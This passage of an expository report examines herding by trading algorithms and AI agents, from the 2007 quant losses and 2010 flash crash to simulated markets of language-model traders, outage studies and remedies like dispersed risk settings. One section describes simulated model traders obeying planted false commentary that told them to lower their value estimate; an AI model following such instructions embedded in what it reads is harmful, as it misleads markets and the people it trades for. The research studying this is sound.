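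Borrowing made such cuts more likely. Suppose a fund owns $4 of shares and has shorted another $4 for each dollar of its investors' money. If the shares it owns fall by 1% and those it has shorted rise by 1%, it loses 8% of its investors' money. According to Khandani and Lo, competition had reduced the profits from these strategies over the previous decade, and funds had borrowed more to keep up their returns.

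Under this explanation, the worst losses fell on the portfolios that overlapped most with the one being sold, which were the ones built with similar methods. This overlap could arise without the managers sharing code or knowing what the others held. Many of the portfolios looked well diversified because they contained several hundred positions, but that offered little protection when other funds held many of the same positions and had to sell them in the same week.

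To test the idea, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that each day bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and shorted the best-performing ones. It also lost money that week, though it had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, during an earlier crisis for hedge funds. The rebound on Friday also fits a temporary wave of forced selling better than a lasting failure of the models. Funds that had cut their positions during the losses missed part of it.

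This evidence is indirect because hedge funds keep their holdings secret. Khandani and Lo called their hypotheses tentative and warned that they might be "far off the mark". Khandani and Lo (2011) later used transaction data and found that the episode was longer and more complicated. Funds had been reducing their positions throughout July, and simulations suggested a short burst of selling on August 1 and a longer one on August 6, the day before the large losses began. From August 8, traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell also withdrew some of their money, so forced sales probably moved prices further.

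August 2007 therefore resembles a fleet of identical controllers less closely than October 1987 does. The funds had their own models and probably their own rules for cutting risk, but they chose shares in the same way, which exposed them to the same losses. Copies of one AI model could become similarly exposed if they picked the same investments over several months, even if no single piece of news made them all trade on the same day.

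### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes. That September, a joint report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The regulators drew on early results from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), which analyzed records of every E-mini trade that day.

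At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale would take. It would try to sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded, and 7,200 after a minute in which 80,000 were traded.

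This rule assumes that high volume means plenty of buyers, which was not true that afternoon. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another, which Kirilenko and colleagues called "hot potato" trading. According to the joint report, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster.

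By 2:45, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini had fallen by 5.1%. Standing offers to buy had dropped to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the seller, Waddell & Reed, objected that its order was only about 1% of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day and that the market normally absorbed such orders easily. Both figures are correct, but daily volume is a poor measure of how much the market can absorb. The final version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues shows that the traders who specialized in buying and quickly reselling never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of the order. The rest had to go to investors willing to hold the contracts longer, who wanted a much lower price.

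Sixteen high-frequency accounts made about 29% of that day's trades by volume. Shortly before the low point they sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices dropped further. Kirilenko and colleagues nevertheless found that these traders' buying and selling was related to price movements in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. The traders usually bought just as prices began to rise and sold just as prices began to fall. On calm days this had little lasting effect, but in a market already short of buyers it worsened the fall. Watching such an algorithm on normal days would therefore not have revealed the danger, just as tests of single solar inverters could not.

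Other explanations put less weight on the large order. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, they accused him of placing about $200 million of E-mini sell orders shortly before the crash and planning to cancel them. Such orders can make other traders expect prices to fall. The data vendor Nanex also disputed the regulators' account of how the large seller had traded.

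In each of these accounts, the algorithms had different owners and purposes. One was meant to reduce a mutual fund's risk, some to make quick profits from small price changes, and others to trade on price gaps between futures and shares. Kirilenko and colleagues describe them as "unrelated trading algorithms". The flash crash is good evidence that automated rules can react to one another's output. It also means that variety among algorithms does not guarantee stability, because different rules can still form a feedback loop.

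### What circuit breakers stop

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices have moved too far. After the 1987 crash, the Brady Commission recommended circuit breakers in the form of price limits and trading halts coordinated across markets. While trading is halted, no sale can lower the price and trigger another, so the cascade stops. A halt also gives buyers time to notice low prices and bring in money. If enough buyers arrive, each later sale moves the price less and the loop gain falls.

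The best-known success of a trading pause came during the flash crash. At 2:45:28 p.m., a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading because waiting orders could have moved the price by more than 6 index points, or about half a percent, in a single jump. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade. The exchange then set a new starting price in an auction. Prices steadied at once and rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but one case cannot prove it, since prices had also become attractive by then. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more use of short pauses followed by an auction, because an auction lets buyers and sellers trade at one price instead of racing one another.

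A longer halt in 1987 was less effective. Shortly after noon on October 20, the day after the crash, the futures exchange in Chicago suspended trading. Most portfolio insurers could no longer sell, and the Dow rose by 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers started selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The halt had not changed their formulas or reduced the backlog of shares that the formulas required the funds to sell. The market recovered later that afternoon, after large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

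Circuit breakers act late because only a large fall triggers them. The market-wide breaker in the United States now has its first threshold at a 7% fall. In the example with k = 0.8, news worth 2% leads to a 10% fall, and the breaker would act only after the fifth round of selling, when almost three-quarters of that fall had already happened. With k = 0.5, the breaker would never act, even though the selling rule would cause half of the 4% fall. A lower threshold would stop cascades sooner but would also interrupt trading on days when prices had good reason to fall.

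The prospect of a halt can cause selling, since investors may want to get out while they still can. On October 19, the last 100 points of the Dow's decline before 2 p.m. came after reports that the New York Stock Exchange might close. Prices were already falling that day, so the timing doesn't prove that the reports caused the drop, but it shows why a halt that follows a published rule may be safer than one that traders have to guess at.

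Halting one market can also leave related markets exposed to further falls. The five-second pause in 2010 covered the E-mini but not individual shares, and some of those kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Later that month, the SEC announced that the exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause across all markets for individual shares in the S&P 500. Such safeguards did not prevent another flash crash on August 24, 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, no longer matched the value of those shares.

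## Language-model traders in a simulated market

Copies of one language model would be much more alike than the algorithms in the 2010 flash crash, which had different owners and followed different rules. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which such copies trade. The copies kept the price close to the asset's true value as long as their information was sound, but when they all read the same false commentary, they pushed the price much further from that value than random trading did. Evidence from real markets is more limited and comes mostly from periods when ChatGPT stopped working.

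### Correcting the price, and everything else

Ross and colleagues split each trader's action into a part that pushes the price toward the true value and a remainder:

action = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

A trader's action is the pressure it puts on the price, and the price changes each round by the average action. λ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the trader's actions at different gaps between value and price. The remainder is any part of the action that doesn't fit the line, such as a reaction to a recent trend, a news story or a shortage of cash. Some of these reactions may be sensible.

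Suppose an asset is worth $120, its price is $100, and λ is 0.5 for every trader. With no remainders, the price rises by $10 in the first round and $5 in the second. The gap soon disappears, so the traders do no harm by acting alike.

If each trader has a remainder of $2 and a separate coin toss decides its direction, the remainders of a million traders typically average out to about a fifth of a cent. If a shared worry instead makes all of them lean $2 toward selling, the price stops rising at $116, where the $2 of selling balances the $2 of correction. Adding more traders doesn't help, because the variance of the average can't fall below a fixed level when the remainders are correlated.

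Identical corrections are harmless only if they are moderate. If everyone's λ were above 2, each correction would overshoot by more than the one before, as can happen with delayed electricity prices.

### Seven models and 64 scenarios

To measure how correlated the remainders are, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 descriptions of a market. The descriptions differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. Each model responded to each description five times, and the researchers averaged the answers. They then calculated how closely the remainders moved together for each of the 21 pairs of models.

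The remainders were more alike in pairs of models with higher average scores on general benchmarks. Ross and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human preference. A pair's average score and whether its models had the same provider together explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs when the scores came from MMLU-Pro, and 48% when they came from Chatbot Arena. Having the same provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of the similarity.

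That conclusion rests on very few pairs. The paper lists eight models for the panel, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and any seven of them include only three pairs with a shared provider. The finding about capability uses all 21 pairs, but these are not independent, since each model appears in six of them. The two benchmarks also rank some models very differently. GPT-5.4-nano ranks seventh of the eight on MMLU-Pro and third in Chatbot Arena.

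Part of the correlation may arise because better models are more consistent. A weak model that answers erratically can't correlate strongly with anything. Two stronger models that both consider the trend and the analysts' views will agree more often, and their agreement counts as a correlated remainder even when the analysts are right.

Higher correlation does not necessarily mean higher risk, because the floor also depends on the variance of the remainders. If a better generation of models raised the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 but halved the variance from 0.030 to 0.015, the floor would fall from 0.009 to 0.0075. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects compete, but their regressions tested only the correlation.

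Across the whole panel, the variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010. This implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so even a large number of such models would count as roughly two independent ones. Averaging many models instead of using one would reduce the typical error by less than a third.

The floor should be higher for copies of one model. They share all of that model's average response, so their floor would be close to 0.021, minus any random variation left after averaging five answers. By this reasoning, spreading traders over many models could cut the floor by up to half, even if it doesn't matter which companies the models come from.

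### A market with sound information

The simulated market had one asset and ran for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and dropped to $90 in round 66. Some traders were copies of a single language model, and the rest were noise traders, who bought and sold at random. Each copy received the current and recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. It then chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how much to trade.

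Ross and colleagues varied the share of model traders and ran each version five times. With all three models they tested, the price followed the true value more closely as copies replaced noise traders. The table shows the results when every trader was a copy.

| Model | MMLU-Pro score | Order size per $1 of mispricing | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 72.4% | 1.51 | $1.33 |
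| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 1.15 | $2.10 |

For comparison, a price that never moved from $100 would have been wrong by about $10 on average.

The model with the lowest benchmark score kept the price closest to the true value, because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between the two. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but general benchmarks were a poor guide to how well a population of copies would price this asset.

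Acting alike was an advantage here because every copy received nearly the right answer. Investors in a real company have to estimate its value from accounts, news and forecasts, and copies of one model could all make the same mistake. Even with sound information, model traders amplified "peak instability" while improving pricing on average, according to Ross and colleagues.

### The same false commentary for every trader

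In another experiment, every model trader also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. In the neutral version, some comments reported worried analysts and others reported good earnings. In the false version, all eight claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure.

With neutral commentary, the price still followed the true value more closely than it did with noise traders alone. With false commentary, the error grew with the share of model traders. When all the traders were copies, the error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone.

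The direction of the orders explains why. With neutral commentary, every order pushed the price toward the true value. With false commentary, the share fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash (used here instead of Flash Lite), 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. When the true value jumped to $120, many copies judged the asset overpriced and sold it.

The selling also probably pushed prices below the level the commentary implied. A market that fully accepted the commentary would have priced the asset 25 to 30% too low, an average error of about $26 to $31. That is around three times the error of a price that never moved, while the observed error was five to seven times that baseline.

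The test was deliberately harsh. The commentary was unanimous, repeated every round and came with an instruction, so the experiment measured obedience to the instruction as well as belief in the commentary. An operator could tell its agents not to trust instructions in news items, which might remove some of the effect. The commentary also kept calling the asset overvalued however far the price fell.

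The simulated market also had no informed traders apart from the copies. In a real market, an investor who had not read the commentary, or did not believe it, could profit by buying the underpriced asset, which would limit the fall in its price. But such buyers have limited money, and in October 1987 there were too few of them.

Using different models might not have helped, because the false belief came from what the traders read. Ross and colleagues did not test this, since each of their markets contained copies of only one model. They also did not test whether the danger grows with the number of traders. Kohli tests possible remedies in a simulation with many assets and several AI providers.

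### Evidence from real markets

To show that AI makes real investors trade alike and that this does harm, a study would need to identify the trades that AI influenced and compare them with similar trades made without AI. It would also need to show that the extra similarity moved prices away from their true value, because investors who all react correctly to the same news also trade alike.

Outages of AI services provide the comparison because they begin for reasons unrelated to the stock market. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined 21 ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It covered 2,340 stocks popular with retail investors (individuals trading their own money), comparing five-minute intervals during each outage with the same times of day on the five previous trading days.

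Retail trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, and stocks moved together less. The strongest common movement accounted for 11.4% of the variation in stock returns, compared with 17.0% at other times. Volatility fell by 9.0%. Its market-wide component fell by 27.5%, more than twice as much as its company-specific component.

These results fit the idea that ChatGPT leads its users to similar views. He also argues that the similarity is harmful. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to keep falling for a few minutes after heavy retail selling and then recover within days, which suggests overreaction. The evidence of harm is weaker, because most of the differences between outages and normal times were only marginally significant. A 27.5% drop in market-wide volatility is also surprisingly large for a 5.6% drop in retail volume. He had no record of what investors asked ChatGPT or which accounts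 used it, so he inferred the link between its answers and their trades.

An abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) also reports lower trading volume and less variable returns during outages, but it attributes the lower variability to a loss of informed trading and finds that trading with AI made prices more informative in the long run. A Singapore Management University summary describes a study in which trading fell markedly only about 30 minutes after outages began, and fell more among institutions than among retail investors. If so, a study of retail trades alone would miss much of the effect.

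The material AI-assisted investors read seems to matter in real markets too. Peng, of Baruch College, and coauthors studied AI-written posts from 2022 to 2024. Posts on Seeking Alpha, an investment site that screens its articles, helped prices reflect information, while those on WallStreetBets, an unmoderated Reddit forum, amplified noise trading.

In all these studies, people still made the decisions. Cryptocurrency markets have more automated trading, but AI there often helps write the trading program rather than choosing each trade. *AIDA* (2026) found that outages of AI services delayed new trading code, while bots already in use kept trading as before. Researchers therefore can't use outages to tell whether those bots behave alike because the same AI helped write them.

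Evidence that similar behavior does damage in a crisis comes from older data. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas, 2026) examines flows of money into shares in 19 emerging markets between 2000 and 2024. Unexpected tightening of US monetary policy led to larger outflows from countries where cross-border bank positions had been moving in step with a global benchmark, but only when markets were already volatile. The result loses statistical significance if the researchers exclude the 2008–09 crisis or define crises by calendar year instead of by volatility. The study measures how similarly positions moved, not whether anyone used AI, and most of its data predate language models.

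### Warnings from central banks

Central banks have warned about AI agents reacting in unison, mostly as a future risk. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on June 30, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that agents could amplify volatility in a stressed market if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers, especially if their objectives have drifted from their original goals. She did not cite a case of this happening. She said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though that could change quickly.

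The European Central Bank (ECB) has put more emphasis on the small number of companies that supply AI. An earlier article in its financial stability review, quoted in Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance*, warned that AI could systematically distort supply and demand for assets if many institutions used it to choose investments and relied on only a few providers. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, names heavy reliance on a few outside providers as an operational risk. This risk differs from that of similar trading because, if a provider fails, many firms could lose a service at once even if their agents never make the same trade.

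The November review includes a special feature, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the feature warns that institutions using the same technology could face shared risks even if they use it for different tasks. It calls for better data on who uses AI, closer oversight of the most important providers and changes to market safeguards.

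Experiments that the ECB described in May 2026 suggest that language models do not always act in unison. AI agents decided whether to redeem an investment, and the best choice depended on what the other agents did. Agents trained by trial and error all rushed to redeem, which left them worse off. Language models reasoned from economic theory, which does not give a single answer in this situation, so they reached different beliefs. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, by contrast, the estimate of the true value and later the false commentary pointed every copy toward a particular price.

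The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden said this work could also examine whether markets need a safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

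## Simulated AI wealth advisers and which kind of variety helps

Kohli tested whether a mix of AI models makes a market safer than copies of one model by simulating AI agents that manage clients' savings. Spreading the agents over more AI providers did not reduce the worst market-wide falls, but giving them different risk settings cut those falls by about half.

### How the agents trade

Each client has an agent that runs on a model from one of five providers. The largest provider serves 80.5% of clients, matching the leading chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026. The agents trade 20 large American stocks. Kohli built the stocks' underlying price movements from real daily returns between 1990 and 2022. In the baseline, the agents manage 5% of the market.

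Agents trade partly on opinions about which stocks will do well. Each opinion combines a view common to all providers, a view specific to one provider, a part specific to the client, and a tendency to expect recent trends to continue. An agent updates its stock picks only when the client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves.

Agents also check risk every day and trade to limit it. Half of them follow a volatility target, which is 12% a year for a client who plans to hold 60% in stocks. When the estimated volatility of that planned portfolio reaches 24%, twice the target, the agent halves the client's stocks to 30%. Thirty percent of agents follow a loss limit and halve a client's stocks once the portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak.

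The agents place all these orders immediately, and their net selling lowers prices:

price fall = stock's daily volatility × √(unabsorbed selling ÷ normal daily volume)

For a stock that typically moves 2% a day, unabsorbed selling worth a quarter of a day's volume lowers the price by 1%, and a full day's volume lowers it by 2%. Buying by other investors removes about 5% of the unabsorbed selling each day. The lower price raises measured volatility and clients' losses, which can make more agents sell.

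Kohli measures the damage by how far the agents' own trading lowers the average stock's price over five days. The *tail loss* is the fall that only the worst 1% of five-day periods exceed. Because the baseline tail loss was 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another, the absolute figures are less reliable than the percentage differences between runs that share the same price history and clients.

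### Why the opinions count as about two investors

The correlation r between two clients' opinions is

r = (1 − h) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × H]

Here h is the share of the variation in opinions that is specific to each client, ρ is the correlation between different providers' models, and H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. Kohli sets h to 0.4, takes ρ = 0.48 from the measurements of Ross and colleagues, and calculates H = 0.66 from the providers' shares. These values give r ≈ 0.49, so the effective number of independent decision-makers in a large population, 1/r, is about two.

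Adding more providers would raise this number slightly. It would be 1.7 with a single provider and only 3.5 with an unlimited number of small ones, because their models would still agree with one another.

The result is more sensitive to h, which Kohli assumed rather than measured. If 80% of the variation were specific to the client, the opinions would be equivalent to those of about six independent investors. But real advice may be less personal than it looks. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four OpenAI models to recommend portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. The recommendations depended mostly on the clients' stated tolerance for risk and hardly at all on their income. When the models had to search the web first, three of the four gave different clients more similar portfolios. Shared web sources could therefore make opinions more alike, but Kohli's simulation leaves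 them out.

### Similar opinions and simultaneous selling

An agent that prefers one stock usually sells another to buy it, so if thousands of agents share the preference, they crowd into the same stock but the market as a whole moves little. When thousands cut risk at once, they sell every stock.

To separate these effects, Kohli let the agents act more strongly on their opinions. Extreme five-day movements of single stocks, measured relative to the market, grew from 3.27% to 4.45%. The tail loss for the whole market barely changed, from 1.95% to 1.86%.

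The timing of trades had a larger effect on the whole market. Kohli compared the agents with a traditional automated adviser that used the same opinions and risk rules but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The agents' tail loss was 1.5 to 1.9 times the traditional adviser's, depending on how much of the market they managed. Staggered reviews work like load diversity, and agents remove that diversity when they check every client every day.

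Greater variety of opinion made the tail loss slightly worse in some runs. This can happen because of the square root in the price formula, which makes a sale move the price less when a large imbalance of buying or selling already exists. If agents sell a tenth of a day's volume in each of two stocks that typically move 2% a day, both fall by 0.63%. But if the agents' shared opinions had already created unabsorbed buying of half a day's volume in one stock and equal selling in the other, the same sales would lower the average of the two by only 0.14%. When Kohli reran the simulation with price falls proportional to selling, the apparent benefit of similar opinions shrank. The estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference, so this is a weak reason to welcome concentration.

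Similar opinions do little harm to the whole market in the simulation partly because they mostly favor some stocks over others. If real models often became pessimistic about all stocks at once, similar opinions would cause simultaneous selling too.

Kohli also tested which measurements a regulator could use as a warning, using 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen settings. Provider concentration in the first half of a run did not predict the tail loss in the second half. An index that combined the agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in that loss. Companies could calculate total trading together without revealing any client's trades.

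### Which remedies reduced the tail loss

The table compares each remedy with the baseline. The last column shows the change in clients' yearly return after costs, adjusted for risk, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Tail loss | Clients' return |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | no change | +0.03 |
| More personal opinions | +3% to +6% | +0.16 to +0.41 |
| Random noise in opinions | 0% to +12% | −0.38 to −2.26 |
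| Trading spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Dispersed risk settings | −52% | −0.02 |
| Cap on the agents' trading | −27% to −59% | −0.03 to +0.58 |
| Spread trading, dispersed settings and a cap | −63% | +0.36 |

Random noise made the agents' opinions less alike but left the risk rules unchanged. It also caused a lot of pointless trading. At the highest noise level, agents replaced a client's whole portfolio about 11 times a year instead of once, and clients paid for the extra trades.

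Dispersed risk settings are a form of parameter dispersion, the method Germany used for its older solar inverters. The agents get different volatility targets and loss limits, and they estimate volatility over different periods. Every client still has a risk limit, but the agents no longer all reach their limits at the same time.

The cap restricts the agents' combined trading once that trading exceeds a set share of normal daily volume. On its own, the strictest cap cut the tail loss by 59%, but it was active on 54% of days and so restricted a lot of ordinary trading. A looser cap, used with spread trading and dispersed settings, was active on only 0.7% of days.

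The remedies overlap, so combining them cut the tail loss by 63%, when it would have fallen by about 76% if their effects had multiplied. Dispersed settings alone achieved most of the reduction. Adding ten equal providers and more personal opinions to the combination made no further difference to the tail loss.

Spreading trades over ten days instead of five cut the tail loss by 36%, but this may overstate the benefit. The tail loss is measured over five days, so some of the selling could continue after the measurement ends. This does not seem to explain the combination's success, because in replays of seven historical crises the combination reduced the largest fall the agents caused at any point by 62% on average.

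The combination also cut the tail loss by 59% to 70% across 14 variations in Kohli's assumptions about prices, trading volume and the agents. Its effect on clients' returns ranged from a loss to a gain, and none of these estimates differed clearly from zero. The remedies therefore seem to cost clients little, but the gains in the table are not dependable.

### Volatility targets and loss limits need different remedies

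Kohli next simulated markets in which all agents used the same kind of risk rule and managed 10% of the market.

| Rule used by all agents | Trading spread over five days | Dispersed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility target | −19% | −65% |
| Loss limit | −34% | −8% |

Volatility targets differ by client but still make everyone sell at nearly the same time. A cautious client with 30% in stocks has a target of 6%, and a bold client with 90% in stocks has a target of 18%. The bold client's portfolio is also about three times as volatile, so both reach their targets when stock market volatility is about 20%. Dispersing the targets makes clients sell at different levels of market volatility. Slower trading helps less because most of the volatility comes from outside events.

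Clients already reach the 15% loss limit at different points because they hold different shares of their money in stocks. The client with 90% in stocks reaches it when the market falls by about 17%, a client with 60% when it falls by 25%, and the client with 30% only when it falls by half. Varying the limits further therefore changes little. When a client reaches the limit, the agent sells half of that client's stocks at once. Selling over five days instead gives other investors time to buy, so prices fall less and fewer clients reach their own limits.

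Kohli's simplified theory had predicted the opposite pairing. It assumed that agents react mainly to volatility from their own trading and that a sale's effect on price never fades. The explanation for the actual result came after the simulation, so it still needs a separate test. Even so, the arithmetic shows that engineers should check when devices or agents would act before adding variety.

### When one provider makes an error

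Using models from different providers helped when one provider's models went wrong. Kohli simulated this by making a single provider's models too pessimistic about stocks for five days, as a manipulated news source might.

| Provider affected | Share of clients | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant consumer provider | 80% | 1.05% (105 basis points) |
| Largest provider in the business market | 40% | 0.67% |
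| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 0.19% (19 basis points) |

When the dominant provider made the error, the market fell more than five times as far as when one of ten equal providers made it. But ten providers have more chances to make an error, so if each were equally likely to make one, diversity would replace a rare large fall with more frequent small ones. That is usually better for financial stability, because a market can recover between small falls.

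Provider diversity did not help when the same false information reached every provider. The market fell by 1.22% with the actual provider shares and by 1.28% with ten equal providers. Spreading out trades, varying the settings and adding a cap together reduced the 1.22% fall to 0.64%.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a mathematical study, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that a fault in a shared model creates a risk that neither more agents nor better monitoring can remove. They call for limits on how much depends on any one model. Kohli's experiment with a single faulty provider supports such limits, but his other simulations suggest that they would do little against a sell-off caused by ordinary risk rules when no model is faulty.

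### Past crises and real language models

Volatility targets are already common outside AI. In *Volatility-targeting strategies and the market sell-off*, Vassallo, Hermans and Kostka (2020) report that funds with up to $2 trillion may follow some kind of volatility strategy. The three researchers calculated that in March 2020 a typical fund of this type, which invests borrowed money as well as its own, would have had to sell assets worth nearly 225% of its capital. It remains uncertain how much such funds contributed to the crash, because their holdings and exact rules are not public.

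When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with AI agents managing 10% of the market, the total fall grew from about 40% to 48%. The agents did not deepen the longer declines of 2008 and 2022, in which they sold early and began buying again before prices reached their lowest point. The danger in the simulation is therefore greatest in fast crashes.

Other investors appear in the simulation only through the price formula. Real traders might buy when the agents sell, or they might sell first, as some did in 1987. The outcome also depends on buyers staying in the market. When Kohli assumed buyers withdrew more strongly in a crisis, the price distortion grew without limit in one of three simulated markets. All three stayed stable with the combined remedies.

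The agents also follow fixed rules, whereas language models can change their behavior in response to others. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested real language models in a market where higher price forecasts lead to higher prices. They chose six models, two of which always produced price bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves and four of which never did. When one agent from each model traded together, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs. Some models that had kept to the asset's true value among their own copies started following the trend when others did. Mixing models therefore made this market less predictable, and bubbles formed more often than when any of the four stable models traded alone.

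Kohli's results come from one author's simulation, and there were no records of real agents' trades to calibrate it against. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no study that had applied standard herding measures to live trading by AI agents. The laboratory evidence they reviewed is mixed. In Federal Reserve experiments, language models followed one another less than people did, but in another study models copied the analyst ratings they were shown.

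Suitable records may soon exist. In September 2026, the brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all its roughly 29 million customers, as Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. More than 150,000 had already opened agent accounts through an earlier, more technical version.

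## Copies of one model asked to choose differently

In Kohli's simulation, AI advisers sold at different times only because Kohli gave them different risk settings. It would be simpler if copies of one model could spread out by themselves. Spreading out is useful for many shared resources. A driver gains by taking the road that others avoid, and a car charger or computing job gains by running when demand is low. But in experiments, copies of one model often choose the same option even when their instructions offer a reward for differing. A major reason is that language models are poor at choosing at random.

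### A forecast that defeats itself

El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that used to have Irish music on Thursday nights. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 come. They don't know what the others are planning, only how many came in past weeks.

Suppose all 100 people trust the same forecast. If it predicts 40 visitors, everyone goes and the bar is packed. If it predicts 80, everyone stays home and the bar is empty. A better forecasting method would not help, because everyone would still react to the prediction in the same way and make it wrong.

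Arthur then simulated people who used different forecasts. Each person had a random set of rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed the one that had recently been most accurate. Attendance kept changing but averaged 60. On average, about 60% of the rules in use predicted a crowd below 60 and 40% predicted one above it, so people didn't all err in the same direction.

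Arthur left readers to work out what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. They would all see the same attendance figures and rate the same rule as the most accurate, so attendance would be 0 or 100 every week.

### How often two copies match

Suppose each copy of a model chooses option i with probability pᵢ. If two copies choose independently, both pick option i with probability pᵢ², so

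probability of a match = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

If two copies choose independently among ten equally likely charging slots, the chance that they pick the same one is 10 × 0.1², or 10%. If both pick one particular slot 70% of the time and the other nine are equally likely, the chance is 0.7² + 9 × (0.3/9)², or 50%. With 1,000 cars, equal odds put about 100 in each slot, while the 70% preference puts about 700 in one.

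Two copies that choose among ten slots with the same probabilities have at least a 10% chance of picking the same one. If they use no randomness, they match every time.

The match rate can be lower if the copies have different inputs, such as serial numbers or user histories, that give them different preferences. The rate is then found by multiplying the two copies' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. If one copy favors the first slot at 70% and the other favors the second at 70%, they match only 5.6% of the time. Identical copies can therefore spread out only by randomizing or by having different inputs.

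### Naming something that nobody else names

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested 301 people and 16 language models on 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a color or a month. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. A second group was offered a reward for giving the same answer as another participant of the same kind, and a third group for giving a different one. Each model answered every question 50 times under each set of instructions. The table shows how often two answers matched.

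| Instructions | People | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other participant | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other participant | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The instruction to differ lowered the copies' match rate from 58% to 27%. But 27% is still the rate expected from two agents picking at random from about four options, while 4% corresponds to about 25 options.

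The models' written reasoning suggests why their answers did not vary more. When they were rewarded for differing, they mostly discussed choosing something obscure. That is sensible for one participant, but copies of the same model tend to think of the same obscure answer.

Results varied widely between models. When copies were rewarded for choosing differently, those of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time and those of Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time. Even the model whose copies matched least often did so more than twice as often as people. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier.

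Using different models helped much more here than in Kohli's simulation, where adding AI providers did not reduce the worst market-wide falls. The naming questions had no common trigger like a jump in market volatility, so the models' different preferences were enough to produce different answers.

### What made the copies differ more

Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to lower the match rate, including changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At the highest usable temperature, copies matched less often under all three sets of instructions, and at the lowest they matched more often. When differing was rewarded, copies still matched more often than people did, even at the highest temperature. A high temperature also made copies worse at matching when matching was rewarded, which is a drawback for agents that have to match in some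 situations and differ in others.

Another method varied the input by giving copies different personas, based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 of the human participants. The personas lowered the match rate between copies of one model, but people still matched each other less often. Personas did not lower the match rate between different models.

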